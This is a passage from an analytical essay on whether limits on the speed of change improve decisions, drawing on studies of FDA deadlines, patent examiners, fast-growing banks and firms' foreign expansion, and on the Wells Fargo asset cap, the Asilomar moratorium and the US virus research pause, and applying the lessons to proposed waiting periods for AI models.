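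The main doubt is how widely results from one kind of puzzle and a single dose apply. The doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe, and people who take a drug regularly may learn to work with it. The knapsack puzzle also doesn't involve values. The experiment does show that motivation can increase without any improvement in decisions.

People who take cognitive enhancers may not notice when the drugs don't improve their thinking. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* tested a wide range of doses and found no effect on thinking, although people felt better. Someone who felt better and worked longer might reasonably believe that the drug was working.

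*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which weak electrical currents to one part of the brain helped people learn about numbers but made it harder for them to use that knowledge automatically. Stimulating another part had the opposite effects. Testing only the targeted ability would have missed the loss in the other.

### What carries over to enhanced people

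Evidence from stimulants suggests that the surgeon who takes a drug to get by on four hours of sleep can't safely rely on their own sense of doing well. Colleagues should therefore track complication rates and test skills that the drug wasn't meant to affect. Evidence from young drivers suggests starting with simple operations under supervision, since a month of taking the drug at home would teach the surgeon little about operating while on it. If the surgeon also wants to think about what to do with the extra hours, talking to people who disagree seems more promising than thinking alone. Those conversations would have to continue, because the effects of one weekend of discussion mostly fade within a year.

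Waiting periods are harder to apply to enhancement. A gun buyer is usually calmer after a few days and can judge the purchase clearly. Someone who has taken an enhancement may still be under its influence when the wait ends, and may approve of changes they would have rejected before taking it. For decisions about values, it would be safer to reflect before the enhancement and write down which changes would be unwelcome. Agar similarly holds that people should judge radical enhancement by their current values.

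None of these experiments varied the speed of an enhancement. Bowman and colleagues gave a single fixed dose of each drug, and the researchers who tried different doses of methylphenidate varied the size of the change rather than how quickly people reached it. Researchers could test speed directly and fairly simply with an existing drug, by bringing one group of volunteers to the full dose on the first day and another over eight weeks. After both groups had spent the same time on the full dose, the researchers could compare the volunteers' decisions, priorities and families' opinions of how they had changed. Half of each group could also meet regularly to discuss what was changing, which would separate the effect of slowness from the effect of reflection.

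## Statistical studies of institutions under time pressure and fast growth

Regulators and companies have worked at different speeds for decades and kept records. Studies of those records mostly test the third link, whether extra time improves decisions. Researchers can't easily assign institutions to change quickly or slowly, as they could assign volunteers to take a drug, so each study has to separate the effect of speed from whatever made the institution fast.

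### Drugs approved just before a deadline

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes the deadlines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to when approving medicines in the United States. At the time, the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

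In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems, such as a withdrawal or a new warning, than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the study and the researchers published a correction, so the effect size in the original paper isn't reliable.

Rushing may not be why drugs approved just before a deadline have more safety problems, because difficult drugs take longer to review. Suppose 2% of easy drugs and 10% of difficult ones later turn out to be unsafe. If reviewers approve the easy ones early and finish the difficult ones just in time, the drugs approved near the deadline will be five times as likely to be unsafe, even if nobody hurried. Drugs approved soon after the deadline make a better comparison, since they were probably just as difficult but got more time.

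Slow approval also causes deaths. A drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a year would prevent about 1,170 in the 14 months that the FDA cut from its average review. An additional unsafe drug would have to kill that many people before its withdrawal to cancel out the benefit of approving the good drug sooner. The people who die waiting are harder to identify than the people a drug has harmed.

A regulator can sometimes avoid this trade-off by hiring more reviewers. Patients then wait less, and each reviewer can spend as many hours on a drug as before.

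### Patent examiners with fewer hours

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied the hours that examiners spend on patent applications. An application to the US Patent Office can take years, but an examiner spends only about 19 hours on it. The law presumes that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason for rejection in that time has to grant one.

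Patent examiners get less time per application with each promotion. For artificial intelligence applications, the allowance falls from 45 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23 at the highest. Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared examiners with themselves at other grades, so the results don't simply reflect lenient examiners winning promotion. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within each technical group, so senior examiners shouldn't get better inventions than junior ones.

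The average grant rate was 68%. The same examiner's grant rate was 10 to 19 percentage points higher at the top grade than at the bottom grade, depending on the statistical model. Examiners also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions.

Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the extra patents were weak by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Patents from top-grade examiners were seven percentage points less likely to have also been granted in both places.

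For a rough calculation with similar figures, suppose an examiner with plenty of time grants 54 of 100 applications, and the European and Japanese offices would both accept half of those, or 27. With half the time, the examiner grants 73, and both foreign offices would accept 43% of those, or about 31. Only about four of the 19 extra patents would therefore pass abroad. Closer scrutiny also has a drawback, since the examiner with more time rejected about four inventions that both foreign offices would have accepted.

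Promotion changes more than the time examiners have. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, according to the patent-law blog Written Description (2014). Frakes and Wasserman could separate experience from promotion because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade. Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted, then eventually drifted down while they stayed at the same grade. After nine years at the top grade, an examiner's grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade.

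Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. Examiners at the highest grades can approve applications without a superior's signature, so they might get lazier. However, grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Supervisors might have relaxed informally, but they would then have had to become stricter again over the following years to explain the downward drift in grant rates, so shorter hours fit the pattern better.

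Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling the hours all examiners get per application would mean 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. On a fixed budget, it would also halve the number of applications the office could process. They cite an estimate that one more year of patent delay could cost the world economy nearly $12 billion. But they also calculate that giving every examiner the hours allotted to the lowest grade would save more in lawsuits than it would cost in wages. In a later proposal, they recommended more examination time together with new fee rules and limits on repeat applications.

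The type of error depends on what happens by default when time runs out. Patent examiners who are short of time grant too many patents because the law requires a grant by default. Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI models has a similar default, since researchers may use the model once the period ends. A rule that requires an approved safety case has the opposite default, so overworked reviewers would tend to cause delay unless somebody pressed them to approve.

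### Banks whose lending grows quickly

Banks can make worse decisions when they grow quickly, even without a formal deadline. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018) ranked listed American banks from 1973 to 2014 by how quickly their lending had grown over three years. Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks did worse than shares in the slowest-growing quarter.

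In the 2016 version of the paper, which covers 664 banks, Fahlenbrach and colleagues put the gap at about 5.4 percentage points a year after allowing for each bank's size, valuation and recent share performance. The fast growers were also about five points more likely to suffer one of the worst falls in share price. The banks' accounts suggest why:

| Fastest-growing quarter compared with slowest | Year of ranking | Three years later |
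|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (average 0.77%) | 0.21 points higher | 0.16 points lower |
| Money set aside that year for bad loans, as a share of loans (average 0.68%) | 0.38 points lower | 0.17 points higher |

The fast growers looked more profitable and seemed to expect fewer losses just after making many of the loans that later went wrong. Stock analysts also missed the problem and expected the fast growers' earnings to keep rising 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the slow growers'.

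Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared banks within the same year, so a recession can't explain the gap. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the result held when they left out recession years. The gap in share returns grew when they compared each bank with itself at different times, so it doesn't come from a few permanently reckless banks. Mergers don't explain it either, since most of the later fall in profits followed growth in the banks' own lending.

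But fast growth may be a result of bad lending rather than its cause. A bank that charges risky borrowers too little will attract a lot of them. A growth cap like the one the Federal Reserve imposed on Wells Fargo might reduce such a bank's bad loans without making the bank more careful.

Managers might also know that the loans are risky and make them anyway, because their pay depends on this year's profits. Fahlenbrach and colleagues think over-optimism is the better explanation, because if the risk-taking were deliberate, boards, auditors and regulators would have had to miss it for more than forty years. In an earlier version of their paper, though, they concede that they can't fully separate these explanations.

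If over-optimism is the cause, slower growth could help by giving banks time to discover bad loans. Suppose a bank needs three years to find out whether its lending standards are sound. If its lending grows by 30% a year and nobody repays early, at least 54% of its loans are less than three years old. At 5% a year, the figure is 14%. Even if both banks are equally over-optimistic about their newest borrowers, the slower-growing one has a much smaller share of its loans at risk when it finds out. This is the "learning by waiting" in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, and it helps only if the bank acts on what it learns.

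### Companies that expand abroad

In 1959 the economist Edith Penrose argued that a company can absorb only a limited amount of growth at once, because people who already know the company have to plan its expansion and train its new managers. Hiring more managers therefore doesn't immediately remove the limit. Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool later compared this to business school, where students on a one-year course may learn less than students on a two-year course, even if the school doubles every input except time.

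Vermeulen and Barkema (2002), in *Pace, Rhythm, and Scope*, tested the idea on 22 Dutch companies that made 741 foreign expansions between 1967 and 1992. They compared each company with itself over time and allowed for its size, debts and range of businesses. If a company has N foreign subsidiaries and has added them at an average of v a year, their estimates imply that its return on assets changes by

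0.412N − 0.108Nv

percentage points. Ten subsidiaries added over ten years raise the return by 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 if the company adds them over five years. Adding them over two years lowers it by 1.3 points. The average return was about 7%, so these are large differences.

Each subsidiary is therefore worth more to a company that expands slowly, but such a company also has fewer of them. The formula gives these results after ten years:

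| Subsidiaries added per year | Number after ten years | Change in return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | +1.8 points |
| 1 | 10 | +3.0 points |
| 2 | 20 | +3.9 points |
| 3 | 30 | +2.6 points |
| 5 | 50 | −6.4 points |

The best speed is about 1.9 a year, while the average in the data was 0.94. Taken literally, the formula suggests that many of these companies would have made more money by expanding faster. Vermeulen and Barkema also conclude that most of them weren't overstretched. The bottom row is much less reliable than the others because five a year is far outside the usual range.

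This pattern could have other causes. The thirtieth subsidiary may be worth less than the third however fast a company expands, because companies choose the best locations first. New subsidiaries may also lose money for a while, and a company that expands fast has more new ones. Vermeulen and Barkema allowed for diminishing returns and looked at profits up to three years later, and reached much the same conclusions about speed. Their sample is a bigger problem, because it includes only companies that had survived for 25 years. It leaves out any that expanded so fast that they went bankrupt, so the study may understate the danger of speed.

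Companies also profited less if they expanded in bursts. For a company with 20 subsidiaries, a typical increase in unevenness lowered return on assets by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points. Vermeulen and Barkema suggest that a burst overloads managers, and that during a long quiet period the company forgets what it learned. The evidence was weaker when they measured profit as return on shareholders' equity, so this result is less secure than the one on speed. If it carries over to AI, it counts against a long pause followed by a rush to catch up, though a company that kept testing and securing its models during the pause would forget less.

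### Whether slower is always better

The patent and bank studies don't show any speed below which slowing down stops helping. Grant rates rose with nearly every cut in examiners' hours. In the bank study, returns fell steadily from the slowest-growing quarter of banks to the fastest, but growth over a single year predicted much less than growth over three. A brief spurt may do little harm, or one year's growth may be too noisy a measure.

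Among the Dutch companies, those that expanded at a middle speed did best. The studies' results differ partly because the studies count different things. A company's total profit reflects what it gives up by expanding slowly, but shareholders' returns don't include the loss to a farmer who couldn't get a loan, and measures of patent weakness don't include the harm to other inventors who are still waiting. More time can keep improving each decision even after the total benefit has begun to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's best speed similarly balances the danger of lingering against the danger of each step.

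The case for a speed limit on AI depends more on whether developers are now moving faster or slower than the best speed. The average Dutch company was apparently below that speed, and the fastest-growing banks were probably above it. None of these studies can be used to tell whether an AI company is above or below it.

### Institutions with wholly new powers

All of these institutions were doing familiar work. Patent examiners apply an established legal standard, and their basic time allowances have hardly changed since 1976. They know to spend an extra hour searching for earlier inventions. Somebody judging whether an AI model will misuse a new ability has no agreed standard, so an extra hour might help less, or it might help more because there is so much left to learn.

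The downward drift in grant rates after each promotion suggests that examiners learned to work within the shorter time they were given. They could do so because applications needed much the same kind of search from year to year. People who oversee AI models may not be able to adapt in this way if each new model behaves differently from the last.

The Dutch companies offer the most direct evidence about novelty. In one of Vermeulen and Barkema's models, ten subsidiaries in a single country raise return on assets by 3.4 points, while ten spread over seven countries raise it by 2.4. The strain was worse when the countries or businesses were very different, although companies already established in dissimilar countries seemed to benefit from the variety. Companies may therefore need to expand more slowly when they take on something new than when they do more of the same. By this reasoning, a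 limit should be stricter for a model that can do new kinds of things than for extra copies of an existing model.

Even in a business as old as banking, bankers and analysts missed risks that took up to three years to appear in the accounts. Anthropic's 14-day wait, or even Amodei's 90 days, would be far too short to expose mistakes that surface that slowly. AI developers do have one big advantage over banks, which can't put a borrower through a thousand recessions before lending. A developer can put a model through thousands of simulated tasks in a day. A short wait may be enough to find faults that appear in such tests, but not those that appear only in real use.

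## Case histories of imposed limits

The banks and companies in these studies mostly chose their own speed. In other cases, a regulator, a funder or a group of scientists has held back an institution or a research field until its controls or judgement improved. Three such cases provide evidence on all four links in the argument for a limit: whether it held, how people used the time, whether they then decided better, and whether the result was worth the delay. The last two also depend on what would have happened without the limit, which is the hardest thing to know.

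### A cap on a bank's size

Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of Wells Fargo, then America's third-largest bank, opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, concluded that Wells Fargo had pursued growth without building adequate ways to manage its risks. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets, averaged over two quarters, at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The cap had no end date. To get it lifted, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out and complete an outside review. The bank could still take deposits and make consumer loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to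 widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's assets clearly held. Tully (2025), in *Wells Fargo was reeling from scandal*, reports chief executive Charlie Scharf's estimate that the bank gave up $600 billion of growth. That would have made it about 31% larger. Over the same period, Citi grew by 34%, Bank of America by 40% and JPMorgan by 58%. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Grew Assets by 11% After Fed Lifted Asset Cap* describes how quickly growth resumed.

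But the cap limited only the bank's total assets. Scharf expanded businesses that earn fees, such as investment banking, and the bank's credit card balances doubled between 2020 and 2024. The cap also couldn't directly prevent the misconduct that had led to it, because an unauthorised account with no money in it adds nothing to a bank's assets. It was useful mainly because it gave the bank's leaders a strong reason to satisfy the regulator.

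### Why release took seven years

At first, that reason made them hurry. The bank itself had asked for a deadline of September 30, 2018 for the outside review. Its directors then wanted all the reforms in place by July 31, although the bank's own auditors warned that this left too little time to check whether the reforms worked. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal emails and minutes to describe what followed.

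The Federal Reserve rejected the bank's first plans in May 2018 as too incomplete to evaluate. One director wondered in an email whether the bank had "rushed the job in our zeal to clear this hurdle quickly". In June the chief executive, Tim Sloan, asked for an extension. He told the regulator that the bank needed time to develop a robust response, but he wrote to his directors that the team could finish on time. He told them one advantage of an extension was that the incoming chief risk officer could review the plan first and would be less likely to recommend fundamental changes.

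The Federal Reserve rejected Wells Fargo's second set of plans in March 2019. By then, Fed staff had noted that the goal of lifting the cap by the end of the year was shaping how managers thought about the repairs. One senior executive worried that the bank was so busy building risk programmes that it wasn't managing its current risks. The House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) found that the bank was no closer to complying with its regulators' orders when Tim Sloan resigned as chief executive in March 2019 than when he took over in 2016.

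So the limit held for more than a year and people worked hard, but much of their effort went into escaping it. The second link failed differently here than it does when a company spends a pause on its products. A company facing a safety test could similarly assign its best people to passing the test.

Scharf took over Wells Fargo in October 2019, 20 months into the cap. He replaced nearly all the senior managers and produced a plan of 3,162 pages with 6,000 tasks. The bank added 10,000 risk managers to its business units. According to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025), the bank submitted its plan in 2020 and the outside review in 2024. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after making its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). It kept the rest of the order in force until March 2026, by which time a second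 outside review had confirmed that the improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The long wait was possible because the cap stayed in place by default. If it had expired after a year, the bank would have been free to grow before the Federal Reserve had accepted its plans.

### Whether the bank improved

In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) credited the repairs to management, the board and strict supervision, and warned that their efforts had to continue. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters doubted that the bank was fixed. In a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), they called the cap a valuable tool and wanted the Federal Reserve to restore it. They listed three recent actions against the bank, over money-laundering controls, fraud on the payment service Zelle,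 and its handling of investment clients' cash. They also cited a survey by a union-backed group in which 84% of branch workers worried about pressure to meet sales goals.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Zelle lawsuit also named JPMorgan and Bank of America, and closer supervision tends to uncover more violations. But the Federal Reserve's conditions concerned the bank's systems, so meeting them doesn't prove that customers suffer less harm. To judge that, outsiders would need to compare the bank's rate of serious violations before, during and after the cap with the rates at similar banks.

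The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's growth cost the bank far more than it had expected. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that the bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in the first year. By one measure cited by InvestmentNews, it had missed out on about $39 billion by the time the cap ended, or $5.3 billion a year. Banking Dive puts the bank's spending on regulatory failings at $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year. So even a shareholder who cared only about profit had good reason to pay for the repairs if they would end the cap.

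Without the cap, the bank would probably have improved more slowly. The Federal Reserve had been sending it private letters since 2013 with little success, and the public orders that two other regulators issued in 2016 hadn't worked either. But the cap alone didn't work for its first 20 months. Sloan left after a hostile congressional hearing and a public rebuke from another regulator, so the cap wasn't the only reason for the new management. The Republican report also argues that the bank was badly managed rather than too big. If that is right, new managers might have fixed the bank while it grew, though the directors would have had less reason to hire them.

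### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was known to have been hurt. They had learned to join DNA from different species and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had planned to use *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to copy genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected in 1971 that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Janet Mertz, the graduate student who had intended to do the work, dropped the project.

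Other researchers soon showed that bacteria could copy foreign genes. *Trust in Science* describes a letter that Berg and colleagues published in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to halt two types of experiment. One type put genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to such self-copying DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists protested.

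The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, their two principles were that researchers should plan containment as part of each experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk.

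The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, turned these principles into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. For the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

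During the moratorium, scientists agreed on precautions but learned little about how dangerous the experiments were. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes a participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could determine the real risk without experimenting. Over the next few years, researchers worked under the guidelines and found the dangers to be minimal. NIH had allowed for changes to the guidelines as experience grew, and it relaxed them. Researchers therefore learned from supervised use, as young drivers do, and the pause helped mainly by getting the supervision in place first.

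Since the danger was small, the moratorium probably prevented little or no harm. It was still sensible given what people knew in 1974, and it delayed research only briefly. The National Library of Medicine says the scientists' caution did much to calm the public. Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it issued the guidelines, recalls about five years of angry hearings, proposed laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Both accounts may be right, since none of the proposed federal, state or local controls that the Library describes became law. Without the moratorium, the fight might have been worse, or the public might have worried less.

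The reflection was also narrow. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts criticism that the conference treated risk as a technical matter and left out ethical and social questions, along with most of the people the technology might affect. Mertz had been uneasy about genetic engineering because of those ethical and social questions. One of her former teachers had asked who would decide how people used gene manipulation, and on whom.

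Commercial plans went ahead during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, arguing that a patent would help control their safe use. Yi finds little evidence that it did. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the safety rules while racing to copy the insulin gene. The limit on experiments gave people time to discuss laboratory safety, but companies already had a large stake in the wider questions by the time those got much attention.

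### The virus research pause

The US government tried a longer pause in October 2014. In 2011, two research teams had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Earlier in 2014, government laboratories had mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu. The government stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It asked scientists already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily.

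The limit initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. It didn't apply to work funded entirely by private or foreign money.

During the pause, the government paid a consulting company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits in a report of more than 1,000 pages. In May 2016 an advisory board, drawing on this work, concluded that only a small share of such experiments were risky enough to need extra oversight. NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a policy under which a panel would review the most dangerous proposals before the government funded them. The pause lasted 38 months, half of them after the board had given its advice.

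Scientists still disagree about whether the new policy was better. Its supporters could say that it focused on the few most dangerous experiments and let useful work on vaccines and surveillance continue. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected in 2019 that the panel approved experiments in secret, so outsiders couldn't judge its reasoning. Only a handful of projects reached the panel. In 2023 the advisory board recommended a broader definition of the research that needed review, which suggests that the policy had missed some dangerous work.

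The government could have paid for the same assessment without stopping any research. The pause probably made officials and virologists take the review more seriously. It also postponed whatever risk the halted experiments carried, though nobody can tell whether it prevented an accident.

### From banks and laboratories to AI

Even if all three limits had plainly succeeded, they would be weak evidence that limits usually work. If limits helped only half the time, three independent cases would still all be successes one time in eight. The cases also aren't a random sample, because they are famous and well documented, while a limit that a company quietly evaded might leave almost no records. Each also lacks a close comparison, such as a bank much like Wells Fargo that faced the same regulators without a cap.

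They are more useful for showing what a limit needs in order to work.

| | Wells Fargo | Recombinant DNA | Virus research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to hold back | One bank | Molecular biologists in several countries | Laboratories with US government funding | A few companies in rival countries |
| What ends the limit | Reforms that the regulator accepts | Agreement on containment | A new review policy | Nobody has agreed on a test |
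| Who can enforce it | A regulator with legal power over the bank | Other scientists, then NIH through its grants | The government, as funder | No single body with power over all the companies |

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, which makes limits easier to impose. But the Federal Reserve had to restrain only one bank, Wells Fargo, and the growth it gave up could go to banks with better controls. If one AI company holds back, its customers may move to a less careful rival. Asilomar suggests that scientists in several countries can hold back together for a few months, but those scientists weren't working for rival governments. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later.

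A clear condition for lifting a limit is harder to set for AI. The Federal Reserve's condition required a lot of judgement, but Wells Fargo could copy working controls from other large banks, and Scharf hired people who had built them. No AI company has yet shown the others how to control a model much more capable than today's.

AI also lacks an enforcer like the Federal Reserve, which could keep a limit in place for seven years. In the pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to resume. NIH had power because it paid for the research, but frontier AI companies mostly raise their own money. The insulin race is a warning, because researchers broke the rules once there was money to be made.

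TD Bank may soon provide a better comparison. In October 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, restricted the bank's growth because of failings in its anti-money-laundering controls. If TD Bank repairs its controls much faster than Wells Fargo did, researchers could look at what its managers did differently in the first two years.
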